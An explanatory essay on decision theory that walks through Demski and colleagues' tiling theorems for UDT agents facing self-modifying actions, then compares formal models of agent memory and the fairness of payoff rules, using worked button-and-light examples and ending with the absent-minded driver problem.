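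In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on proofs. Before such an agent hands control to a successor with the same proof system, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about itself could prove every statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues start from that observation and describe their results as sketches.

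### Self-modifying actions and effective policies

The paper represents a policy as a set of pairs, each consisting of an observation and an action. (Anything the agent remembers counts as part of its observation.) Some actions are self-modifying, and each of these forces a specified set of pairs into the policy. Every self-modifying action also has a counterpart that looks identical from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to solder them.

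Suppose the lamp program starts each round at a workbench, before the lamp lights up. It can wait, solder or pretend to solder, and soldering forces it to press right on red. Its policy as written is in the middle column:

| Observation | Policy as written | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Workbench | Solder | Pretend to solder |
| Green | Left | Left |
| Red | Left | Right |

To find the effective policy, we replace a self-modifying action with its twin, set any actions that the self-modification forces, and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. One pass is enough here, but we would need two if soldering had instead forced a second self-modifying action on green, which in turn forced "right" on red.

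A program's outward behaviour is the same with either policy. It presses left on green and right on red, so it earns $10 a round under the original payout rule, even though the first policy lists the wrong press for red.

Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends in exactly one policy, so anyone writing a decision problem has to choose available actions for which this holds. If soldering at the workbench forces "right" on red and another modification on green forces "left" on red, the result depends on which we replace first. If two modifications force each other, replacing either one puts the other back, and the process never ends. The formalism also requires every modification to work with certainty.

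### A proof for agents that choose whole policies

The paper's first fairness assumption, Policy Fairness, is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected payoff. Writing eff(π) for the effective policy of π and E(π) for the payoff the agent expects if π is its policy:

eff(π₁) = eff(π₂) implies that E(π₁) = E(π₂).

Demski and colleagues take the idea from Yudkowsky's work on fair problems. Policy Fairness is stricter than a condition that lets the environment read the policy as written. The two policies in the table differ at the workbench, so an environment that could read them in full could give them different payoffs. Under Policy Fairness, the environment may depend only on the right-hand column.

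The version of UDT described so far, which compares whole policies, is what Dai called UDT 1.1. The first theorem is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. If a policy π includes self-modification, its effective policy eff(π) does not, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) therefore have the same expected payoff, which means that every policy with self-modification has an equally good alternative without it.

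Suppose the environment charges $4 to any program that reaches the lamp with its circuits unaltered. The program that solders earns $10 and the one that pretends earns $6, although they have the same effective policy. A UDT 1.1 agent that knows about the charge will solder, as will almost any other agent that wants the money. This is why Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption. A fair environment may still reward what looks like soldering, because the agent can collect that reward by pretending.

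Unfairness can also be harder to spot. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 forum post, points out that traps like Skalse's give an agent a reason to switch to another procedure. For example, an environment might keep a copy of the lamp program's original code and pay $10 if the program and the copy press different buttons on red. A program that chooses "right" gets nothing, because the copy chooses "right" too. A program that has "left" written down but solders itself to press right gets $10, because soldering doesn't alter the copy. The payout rule mentions only button presses, but it violates Policy Fairness.

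The proof needs only half of Policy Fairness, namely that an agent never gets a higher payoff by actually modifying itself than by behaving the same way without the modification. An environment that penalized programs for modifying themselves would be just as unfair as one that penalized them for not doing so, but it would give the agent another reason not to self-modify.

"Never strictly prefers" also allows ties. Soldering and pretending both bring $10 in the original problem, and UDT 1.1 could pick either. The 2018 post deals with ties by having the agent keep its current way of choosing.

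The expected payoffs in all these assumptions come from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes it faces the $4 charge will solder even in a fair environment, and an agent that hasn't heard of a real charge will leave itself alone and pay it. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore has to check that the environment is fair and that the agent knows it.

### Choosing one action at a time

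Demski and colleagues don't find this first theorem very satisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust or distrust. UDT 1.1 is also impractical, because with two actions available at each of 100 observations, it has to compare about 10³⁰ policies.

The goal is a tiling theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle. Such a theorem should allow for an agent that can't predict what it will do later, and so has to base its trust in its future self on general facts about how it will choose.

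UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, is more promising because it chooses one action at a time. When it makes an observation, it picks the response with the highest expected payoff according to the beliefs it held before the observation. With 100 possible observations and two actions at each, that takes 200 evaluations. The agent may be uncertain about what it would choose at other observations.

This causes problems when choices have to match. Suppose a predictor forecasts which button the lamp program would press for each colour. It pays $10 if the program would press right for both, $6 if it would press left for both, and nothing otherwise. The lamp is green, and the program thinks it would press left on red with probability q, whatever it does on green. Its expected payoff is 6q dollars for pressing left and 10(1 − q) dollars for pressing right, so it prefers left whenever q is above 0.625.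 The same reasoning applies on red, so a program that starts out expecting to press left does so on both colours and gets $6, while UDT 1.1 gets $10.

This program would solder itself to press right on both colours if it could, because its expected payoff is $10 from soldering and about $6 from pretending. The environment satisfies Policy Fairness, so fairness alone doesn't stop UDT 1.0 from rewriting itself.

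The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, evaluated separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's action at the same observation. The soldering program fails this condition. Pretending to solder and then pressing right on both colours is worth $10, the same as soldering, but pretending looks worth only $6 when the agent evaluates it alone.

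Together, the two assumptions imply that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's action at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. Since the effective version's action is not self-modifying, this contradicts the strict preference.

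The paper criticizes its own proof for nearly assuming its conclusion. The agent trusts itself because it is assumed to believe that its own decisions are good, which the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Nothing about how the agent makes decisions explains why it should believe this.

### Trusting a choice the agent has not yet worked out

The third theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five narrower assumptions. One assumption has "argmax" in its name, which means the option with the highest value.

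- **Limited Self-Modification:** each self-modifying action forces exactly one action, at a different observation, and the forced action is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action has the same expected payoff as its twin combined with the forced action.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** for any two observations, there is a best pair of actions. The agent expects at least as much from making the best first choice and then taking "whichever second action belongs to the best pair" as it does from the best pair written out explicitly.
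- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the action that looks best at one observation alone also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected payoff at each observation, though it need not know which action that is.

Return to the original payouts, with soldering forcing "right" on red, and suppose the program is sure to press left on green. The argument then goes as follows:

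1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and pressing right on red, which is $10.
2. That can't be more than the value of the best pair made up of an ordinary action at the workbench and any press on red, which is also $10.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least $10 from the best ordinary action at the workbench if it will make whichever press on red belongs to the best pair.
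4. By Action Coordination, this is the press that looks best on red alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will make the press that looks best, so assuming this tells it nothing new. The best ordinary action at the workbench is therefore worth at least $10, and soldering is no better.

The agent relies only on knowing how it will choose, as the Vingean Principle requires, so it never has to work out which button it will press on red.

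The proof uses fairness in its first step. Fine-Grained Fairness is partly a condition on the agent's beliefs about itself, so it can fail even when Policy Fairness holds. Suppose the agent isn't sure it will press the correct button on green, and takes soldering as a sign that it is a careful program and will. It might expect $10 from soldering but only $7.50 from pretending and pressing right on red, because without that sign it thinks it has an even chance of getting green wrong. Each policy still earns the same as its effective policy, but this agent has a reason to solder.

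### How much the other assumptions carry

Demski and colleagues worry most about Faith in Joint Argmax, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The agent has to value its action as highly as if it could predict it, even though it doesn't have to predict it. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

The lamp program shows what can happen without this assumption. Suppose the program knows it will choose the press with the higher expected payoff on red, but it hasn't finished the calculation. It assigns an 80% probability to choosing "right", which would earn $10 a round, and 20% to choosing "left", which would earn $5. Leaving the choice until later then looks worth $9 a round and soldering looks worth $10, so the program solders, even though it would have chosen "right" anyway.

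The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others developed a framework that handles this self-reference without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible.

The paper calls the limits on self-modification "obviously severe", and the theorem depends on them. Suppose the matching problem has a third lamp colour, and the program gets $10 for pressing right on all three colours, $6 for pressing left on all three and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press left every time, it would lose $6 by changing one or two presses but gain $4 by changing all three. Action Coordination compares only two observations at a time, so it doesn't rule out this situation. The theorem excludes a modification that changes all three presses only through Limited Self-Modification. The program can therefore satisfy the theorem while earning $4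 less than it could.

The 2018 post gives another reason for an agent to rewrite itself in a fair environment. Suppose the environment rewards a "hamster dance" that the agent only partly remembers but another program knows in full. If the agent can calculate the other program's next step, it can copy that step without rewriting itself. Otherwise, it may do better by turning itself into the other program. *Understanding Trust* can't represent this choice, because each self-modifying action there comes with an explicit list of the actions it forces. This is a serious omission, since a common reason to replace a program is that the new one can work out things the old one can't.

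Demski and colleagues expect that Limited Self-Modification can be relaxed considerably, but that some limit must remain if the agent has to learn. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

Most of the trouble with Faith in Joint Argmax comes from calculations the agent hasn't completed. Demski and colleagues would like to model such an agent with logical induction, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which for a logical inductor can be almost anything because it has done little computation. They want the agent to use what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to.

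One example of this is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent first sees some practice flips. The predictor then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice flips. If the chance of heads is h, a policy of paying gains 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars on average, which is positive when h is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine practice flips put h at 10/11, so the agent should pay after eight straight heads and refuse after ten. In the other version, the chance of receiving the $100 equals the probability that the agent would pay, averaged over all the practice flips it might have seen, so the agent should pay whichever flips it saw.

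UDT 1.1 takes the practice flips into account only when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but nobody has a satisfactory version of UDT that does this. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. They suggest using the agent's complete set of beliefs, but this is too large for an ordinary logical inductor to assign probabilities to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can do so, though Demski and colleagues think it needs further conditions before UDT can use it.

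*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up, relaxes the third theorem's assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax, requiring it to be only approximately true. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. The program that valued its later choice at $9 instead of $10 therefore prefers soldering by at most $1.

The follow-up considers agents that face the same choices many times and learn from the results. It gives conditions under which the average preference for self-modification shrinks to zero. One set of conditions restricts how the agent's choices at different observations depend on each other. Another requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The agent doesn't have to rewrite itself to run these experiments, because under Fine-Grained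 Fairness it can find out what soldering is worth by pretending to solder and pressing right on red.

The proof in the 2018 post couldn't allow experiments, because it relied on the agent always taking the action that looked best. The follow-up can allow them, because it concerns averages over many rounds. But a small average preference for soldering is weak protection against a permanent change. If the agent preferred soldering by $1 in the first round, 50 cents in the second, 33 cents in the third and so on, the average over 1,000 rounds would be less than a cent, even though the agent would have soldered itself in the first round.

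Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), removes a different idealisation. As Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) explains, the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class of actions that always work and have known effects. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Pressing a button might jolt a circuit, so it differs only in degree from soldering one. Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

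He has also considered trust without UDT. MATS's profile *Abram Demski* describes a project on agents that update on what they observe. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the goal is to determine when one should trust the other.

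## Modelling the storing and recalling of memories

In their proofs about self-modification, Demski and colleagues count anything an agent remembers as part of its observation. An author can instead place memory inside the agent, treat storing as an action, or assume that the agent never forgets. The same payouts can be fair under one of these models and unfair under another.

### One bit and two buttons

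A light shows red or green, each half of the time, and then goes out. Five steps later, the agent faces a red button and a green button, and it earns $10 for pressing the one that matches the light. In between, it can store one bit.

Agent A stores 1 after red and 0 after green, and presses the red button if it finds a 1. Agent B stores 0 after red and 1 after green, and presses the red button if it finds a 0. Both always press the matching button, so both earn $10 a round.

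Now suppose the environment also pays $5 whenever an agent stores a 1 after red. A collects the $5 in half of its rounds and averages $12.50, while B never collects it and averages $10.

### A complete history

The simplest model lets the agent consult everything it has seen and done, at every step and without penalty. A policy then gives an action for each history. The agent has nothing to store, so the model has no bit, and A and B become the same policy, which is to press the button that matches the light. The environment can depend on the history, or on what the agent would do after other histories. The $5 bonus cannot be defined in this model, because no input to the payoff function includes a bit.

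This model fits an agent that can process enough of its past at once. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) define an agent's context length as the number of past steps it can process. They also count the steps from an event to the decision that needs it, including both ends. If the light shines at step 1 and the buttons appear at step 6, the count is 6. An agent with a context length of 6 can look back at the light directly, which they call short-term memory. An agent with a context length of 5 has to carry the colour forward some other way, which they call long-term memory. The complete-history model is accurate for the first agent but wrongly lets the second look back at the light too.

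The same task can therefore test short-term memory in one agent and long-term memory in another. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that experimenters who ignore this may credit an agent with long-term memory when everything it needed was still in its context.

### A hidden internal state

A Cartesian world model draws a boundary between the agent and its environment. It has environment states, observations, internal states and actions, and four maps connect them:

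- **Observe** takes the state of the environment and gives an observation.
- **Orient** takes the observation and the agent's old internal state and gives a new internal state.
- **Decide** takes the internal state and gives an action.
- **Execute** takes the state of the environment and the action and gives the environment's next state.

Memory is part of the internal state. The agent stores the bit through its orient map and uses it through its decide map. A's orient map turns red into 1, and its decide map turns 1 into a press of the red button. B's orient map turns red into 0, and its decide map turns 0 into a press of the red button, so B presses the same buttons as A. Neither observe nor execute takes the internal state as an input, so the environment can respond to the bit only through the button the agent presses.

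Payoffs are a separate matter, since an author can attach value to any of the four kinds of object, including internal states. If payoffs depend only on environment states and actions, A and B earn the same. The $5 bonus is unfair under this model because it is a payoff for being in a particular internal state, so it pays two agents differently although they do the same things in the same circumstances.

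*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, uses a similar structure. One function reads from memory before the agent acts, and another updates the memory afterwards. Neither function is one of the agent's actions, even though the update may summarise or delete stored content, or resolve contradictions in it.

A theorem about such agents helps to explain why the bonus seems arbitrary. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider situations that look the same at the moment of choice but call for different actions. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in all of them must arrive with different memories. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the light problem, ignoring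 discounting, an agent that falls at most $1 short of the best average on each colour needs a distance of at least

1 − 1/10 − 1/10 = 0.8.

A bit that is wrong 10% of the time gives exactly this distance. Swapping the 0s and 1s doesn't change the distance, so under the theorem the agent must record the colour but can use either code. The bonus is for the part of the memory that success at the task doesn't determine.

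### Memory as part of the observation

If storing a bit is one of the agent's choices, the two policies in the formalism of Demski and colleagues are:

| Observation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Store 1 | Store 0 |
| Green light | Store 0 | Store 1 |
| Buttons, remembering 1 | Press red | Press green |
| Buttons, remembering 0 | Press green | Press red |

The policies differ in every row. Storing a bit changes what the agent will observe later but not how it responds to each observation, so none of these actions is self-modifying. Each policy is therefore its own effective policy, and A and B have different effective policies.

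Policy Fairness requires equal payoffs only for policies with the same effective policy, so it allows this pair to receive different payoffs. An environment that pays the $5 bonus satisfies it, and so does one that pays $5 to any policy that presses red on remembering a 1. Such payoffs are allowed because the paper includes memories among the observations and lets payoffs depend on the whole policy, though it doesn't argue for them.

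An agent that has to respond differently to the same buttons needs something in its observation to tell the two cases apart. Leaving memory out of the observation and treating storage as self-modification does not remove this need. On seeing red, the agent would force "press red" into its policy for the buttons, and on seeing green it would force "press green". The formalism rules this out because the two modifications force different actions at the same observation.

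### Writing as an action

The fourth model also shows the agent its memory, but separates the memory from everything else. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) attach an external memory to an ordinary environment. At each step, the agent observes a pair ⟨o, m⟩, where o comes from the outside world and m is the current content of the memory. It then chooses a pair ⟨a, w⟩, where a acts on the outside world and w writes to the memory.

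The memory has four parts, ⟨M, W, Γ, η⟩. M is the set of possible contents and W is the set of writing actions. Γ gives the probability of each new content, given the old content, the writing action and what has just happened outside the memory. η gives the starting content. For a one-bit memory, M is {0, 1}, W is {write 0, write 1}, and Γ sets the bit to the chosen value.

Under this model A and B perform different actions after red, so an environment that depends only on actions may pay them differently. The $5 bonus therefore passes the equal-payoff test even at the strictest level. B can also write 1 after red, so if it knows about the bonus, it can switch to A's code and average $12.50.

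The model allows such payoffs but does not require them. In the environments that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, the reward depends on the outside state and the outside action a, and w affects it only through what the agent later does. A and B would earn the same reward in those environments.

| Model | Where the bit appears | What payoffs may depend on | The $5 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | Nowhere | Outside observations and actions | Impossible to state |
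| Hidden internal state | Inside the agent | Outside observations and actions | Unfair |
| Memory as observation | Among the observations | The effective policy, including responses to memories | Satisfies Policy Fairness |
| Writing as an action | Among the actions and observations | Everything the agent does, including writing | Fair |

### Paying by external behaviour

An author who wants memory codes never to matter can say so directly. Let h be an outside history, which lists the outside observations and outside actions so far and leaves out everything that happened inside the agent. An agent's external behaviour is the function

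ext(a | h) = the probability that the agent takes outside action a after outside history h.

If an agent has a hidden state and no randomness, we can calculate what it does after a history h by passing the observations in h through its orient map one at a time and then applying its decide map. If the history begins with a red light, A reaches the buttons with internal state 1 and B with internal state 0, and both press red. If the agent's memory is random, we average over the internal states it might be in, given h. We only need to consider histories that the agent's own choices could have produced.

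The stricter fairness rule is then:

ext(A) = ext(B) implies that A and B have the same expected payoff.

This is the equal-payoff test applied to action probabilities, with memories removed from the observations and memory operations removed from the actions. The $5 bonus fails this test because A and B have the same external behaviour, but A averages $12.50 and B averages $10.

An environment that passes this test also satisfies Policy Fairness. A policy has the same external behaviour as its effective version, so two policies with the same effective policy behave the same externally, and the environment must give them the same payoff. The proof that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself therefore still works, provided that the agent knows how the environment assigns payoffs. The converse is false, because the bonus satisfies Policy Fairness but fails the test.

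### What the stricter rule excludes

The rule excludes some payoffs that seem reasonable. Suppose that keeping a 1 in storage uses power and costs $1, while keeping a 0 is free. With a fair light, A and B each store a 1 half of the time and average $9.50, but an agent that uses A's code and keeps a second copy of the bit averages $9. If the light is red 80% of the time, A averages $9.20 and B averages $9.80. All three agents have the same external behaviour, so the rule forbids any charge for storage, even though storage uses power in real machines.

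It also excludes memories that others can read. Suppose a rival sees the bit just before the agent presses a button, and takes $4 from the agent if it correctly guesses which button the agent will press. The rival assumes that 1 means red, so it is always right about A, which is left with $6, and always wrong about B, which keeps $10. B's unusual code keeps its memory secret. Under the rule, this is unfair to A, though most people would probably count secrecy as a real advantage. If the rival knew each agent's code, it would take $4 from both, and this pair would pass the test.

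Written notes are harder to classify. Suppose A and B each write their bit on a slip of paper and read it when the buttons appear. If the slip is part of the agent, the rule forbids any payoff that depends on it, including the price of the paper and a fine for littering. If the slip is part of the environment, writing on it is an external action and reading it is an external observation. A and B then differ in their external behaviour, so the rule permits the $5 bonus again. Whether the bonus is allowed therefore depends on where the author draws the boundary between agent and environment.

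The fairness rule can permit a penalty for the time an agent spends storing a memory, even when it forbids a penalty for the storage itself. If the agent has to pause for a step to store its bit while the environment's clock keeps running, the pause is part of its external history. The environment may therefore reward it differently from an agent that doesn't pause.

### How writing became an action

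Treating memory as something an agent operates goes back to the early 1990s, when Michael Littman discussed a hypothetical agent that could learn to control a set of external bits. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) reported the first experiments. Its everyday examples were shopping lists, a string around a finger and a book left by the door, which help people remember by changing what they will see later.

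In one test problem, a cart must drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back. The cart can't see whether it is carrying a load, so the stretch in between looks the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left. With five locations, both learning algorithms tested usually found the shortest solution, in runs of 1,000 attempts each. In a version with a second loading point that ruined the trip, only one algorithm came close to the best policy.

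Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to add memory bits. The first adds an action for each bit, so writing takes at least one step. The second lets the agent write all its bits at the same moment as it moves. With two moves and eight bits, the first design has 10 actions and the second has 2 × 2⁸ = 512. They usually preferred the first because it has fewer actions, but its extra steps delay rewards. If each step reduces the value of later money by 10%, one step spent writing reduces the value of a $10 prize to $9. They suggest removing this penalty by not discounting steps spent on memory.

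Toro Icarte and colleagues give two reasons why bits did not work well on larger problems. The action space is large, and an agent can write things that never happened. In one example, gravity pulls the agent down as it tries to reach a cookie, so it should first press a button that turns gravity off. The agent can't see whether gravity is on, so it has to record this in its bit. But nothing stops it from writing "off" without pressing the button, and a learner may then treat its situation as promising, as if the way to the cookie were clear.

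A smaller example shows how this misleads a common learning method. An agent receives a reward of 1 for performing three actions in the right order, and its memory can hold only the last action it chose to save. If it skips the first action and saves the second, its memory is the same as on the correct path. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. A learner that relies on its estimate for the next step values this shortcut at 0.9 and the correct first action at 0.81. It therefore switches to the shortcut, which brings no reward, and then keeps moving between the two.

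Their remedy was to limit what the agent can write to memory. It may save its current observation in a small buffer or leave the buffer unchanged, so it can only remember what it saw. A second design also saves the action. In two corridor problems, agents with these buffers succeeded, while agents with an LSTM, a standard neural network with built-in memory, did no better than chance. On ordinary processors, training with the simpler buffer was 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast as training with an LSTM.

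Saving observations also removes most of the freedom that separates A from B, since an agent that saves a red light has "red" in its buffer and can't call it 0. Some freedom remains, because one agent might save only red lights and read an empty buffer as green, while another does the reverse. They behave the same externally, but an environment that paid $5 for saving a red light would still pay them differently. The stricter rule also ignores how hard a code is to learn. Two codes can be worth the same once mastered, even if a learner finds one easily and never settles on the other.

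### Training agents to manage memory

Language-model agents have made the fourth model practical. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and long tasks exceed that limit. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from hand-written memory rules to systems that learn some memory operations, and then to systems that learn all of them by reinforcement learning. *AtomMem* (2026) is an example of the last kind, in which the agent learns when to store, retrieve, update or delete memories.

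In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ordinary file commands and rewarded it only for finishing the task. Their environments occasionally clear the agent's context, so it keeps only what it has written to files. A small model trained this way succeeded on 54.4% of tasks on average, compared with 48.0% when it learned to compress its context instead and 25.3% when it used six special-purpose memory tools. When they stopped the model from learning directly from its memory-writing steps, its success rate fell to 21.1%.

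The content of the files mattered too. Blanking them at the first clearing reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes from a mismatched task reduced it by 11.5. But the content affected the training signal only through the work that followed, so agents with opposite codes would earn the same reward for the same finished work, as the stricter rule requires.

Other designs reward or penalise the memory operations themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests rewarding the agent for success and penalising it each time it reads its memory. In the light problem, an agent that guesses without reading its bit averages $5, so it should stop reading if a reading costs more than $5. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a separate model scores the quality of each memory action. Rewarding memory actions directly can distort them. Suppose the environment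 pays b dollars for storing a 1, whatever the light's colour. An agent that records the colour then averages 10 + b/2 dollars, and one that always stores a 1 and then guesses averages 5 + b dollars, so the agent earns more by not recording the colour when b is above 10.

A later system goes furthest in reading what the agent writes. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, train a small model with no task reward at all. A larger model, the teacher, goes over each piece of text that the small model produces, including the text it saves to memory. The signal for each piece is

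log(teacher's probability of writing it) − log(student's probability of writing it).

Suppose the teacher would write 1 after red with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms, the signal is about 0.59 for writing 1 and about −1.61 for writing 0. Training would push B towards A's code, even though B presses the right button every time.

This would break the stricter rule if it were used to test agents, but it worked well for teaching. The trained model succeeded on 64.6% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model that had the same file memory but learned from task rewards. Most of the gain disappeared when Luo and colleagues removed the signal from the text saved to memory, while removing it from an equal amount of text chosen at random left success at 63.3%. They measured success by the finished tasks, so the comparison between models did not reward a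 model for using the teacher's code. An author can use one payoff for training and another for testing, and only the testing payoff needs to be fair.

Some designs separate the memory part of a step from the rest. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) records the situation once after the memory operation and again after the outside action, so that the agent's learning algorithm doesn't credit one with the effects of the other. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), a small controller chooses between operations such as retrieving, consolidating, forgetting and doing nothing. The language model that carries out the task is part of the controller's environment. If the controller is the agent, its memory operations are its external behaviour, so the stricter rule allows the environment to reward them.

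File memory blurs the boundary in practice. Both papers by Luo and colleagues note that a single command can act on the task and on the agent's files at once. An agent repairing a program might leave its notes in the program's folder and fail a test that counts the files there, while another agent could make the same repair, keep its notes elsewhere and pass.

### The environment as memory

An agent can also use the world as a memory without a special writing action. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees a folded page, she knows she must have seen it unfolded before.

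They prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can remove at least one observation from it and predict the next observation just as well. They also say that an agent externalises memory if it would need more internal capacity to do as well in a copy of the environment without reliable artifacts.

The experiments use a 13-by-13 grid with a hidden goal. Learners with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path to the goal earned more reward than learners with 64 weights and no path. On its own, this is weak evidence about memory, since the experimenters drew the path and it shows the way to the goal. But some learners also benefited from paths that wandered at random and from landmarks that didn't lead to the goal.

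The closest case to remembering is an experiment in which the agent's movements leave a trail that fades. With 256 weights, learners that could see their trail did at least as well as larger learners that couldn't. The evidence at 400 weights was not statistically significant. The agents got no reward for leaving a trail and had no separate action for doing so.

Martin and colleagues contrast this with the work of Peshkin and colleagues, whose agents have explicit bits to set and clear. The contrast matters for fairness because an agent can't leave a trail without walking. Suppose an agent with no storage sees a red light, walks to the red button and waits there, so that its position serves as its memory. It presses the same button as A and B, but its external behaviour is different, so the stricter rule allows the environment to charge it $1 for the walk. The rule would not allow a $1 charge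 for storing a bit, even though the bit does the same job.

### Choosing a model

Whether to model memory as internal to the agent can depend on how a stored memory affects the payoff. If it does so only through the agent's later external actions, memory belongs inside the agent, and the environment should base the payoff on external behaviour. If anything else can read the memory, change it or penalise the agent for it, the author should model storing as an action and recalling as an observation, and state those effects in the payout rule.

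Two of the models have narrower uses. The complete-history model is a convenient shorthand for internal memory when the agent's context reaches back far enough and using it takes no resources. Counting memory as part of the observation suits proofs about policies, such as the tiling theorems, but an author who wants codes not to matter has to add the stricter rule to Policy Fairness.

A weakness of this test is that every physical memory affects something else, since storage takes power and time and gives off heat. Taken literally, the test would make every memory operation an action. An author therefore needs a tolerance, and can set it by comparing the side effects with the differences under study. A cost of a tenth of a cent per bit hardly matters if the agents' results differ by several dollars, but it could determine which of two agents does better if both press the right button equally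 often.

An author who wants A to beat B can also abuse the test by adding the $5 bonus, declaring that storing is an action and calling the result fair. One safeguard is to require that every agent in the comparison can choose what it writes. If B's code is fixed in its hardware, B can't choose to "write 1 after red", and the bonus penalizes B for how it is built.

Different kinds of agent are still awkward to compare. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 218 papers on agent memory and sorts the systems by where they keep it. Some use the model's weights or temporary internal states, and others use text records or databases outside the model. Suppose one agent of each kind attempts the light problem, and the database charges 50 cents per entry. The agent with internal memory earns $10 and the one with the database earns $9.50. This environment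 is fair if writing to the database counts as an action, but unfair if both memories count as internal. Someone deciding which system to buy should include the 50 cents, but someone asking which system makes better decisions should probably leave it out.

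## Handling environments that erase, alter or copy memories

In all four models of memory, only the agent changes what it remembers. But an environment could also wipe the stored bit, overwrite it, or copy the agent along with its memories. Engineers reset programs between tests, and anyone with access to a program's files can edit them, so an author may well want to include such changes in a problem.

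### Reading a memory and changing it

The rival who looks at the agent's bit before the agent presses a button only reads a memory. Changing the bit also affects what the agent does next, so agents that would otherwise behave alike can behave differently.

Agents A and B record the light's colour in opposite codes, and each earns $10 a round. If the environment flips the stored bit in 10% of rounds, both agents press the wrong button in those rounds and average $9. A third agent, C, stores three copies of the bit and goes by the majority. If each copy flips independently 10% of the time, two or more flip in only 2.8% of rounds, and C averages $9.72. Resetting the bit can make A and B earn different amounts. Suppose A stores red as 1 and B stores it as 0. If the light is red 80% of the time and the environment sets the bit to 0 in 20% of rounds, A averages $8.40 and B averages $9.60.

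When nothing tampers with their memories, all three agents have the same external behaviour, so both environments break the rule that rewards may depend only on external behaviour. That rule seems too strict, since C's extra copies are a sensible precaution. To give C credit for them, we can count altered memory as an observation from the environment. A fair environment must then treat two agents alike if they store the same things and respond in the same way to whatever they find in memory. An environment that wipes every agent's memory at step three passes this test, but one that wipes the memory only of programs containing a lookup table fails.

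The agent also has to know about the changes. If the environment flips the bit in 90% of rounds, an agent that knows this presses the opposite button and averages $9. An agent that trusts its memory averages $1, and the problem is not calibrated for that agent.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew or did. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver in a bar plans his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

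Any plan he makes must treat both junctions alike. Exiting every time brings 0, and continuing every time brings 1. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he averages

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25. The best p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

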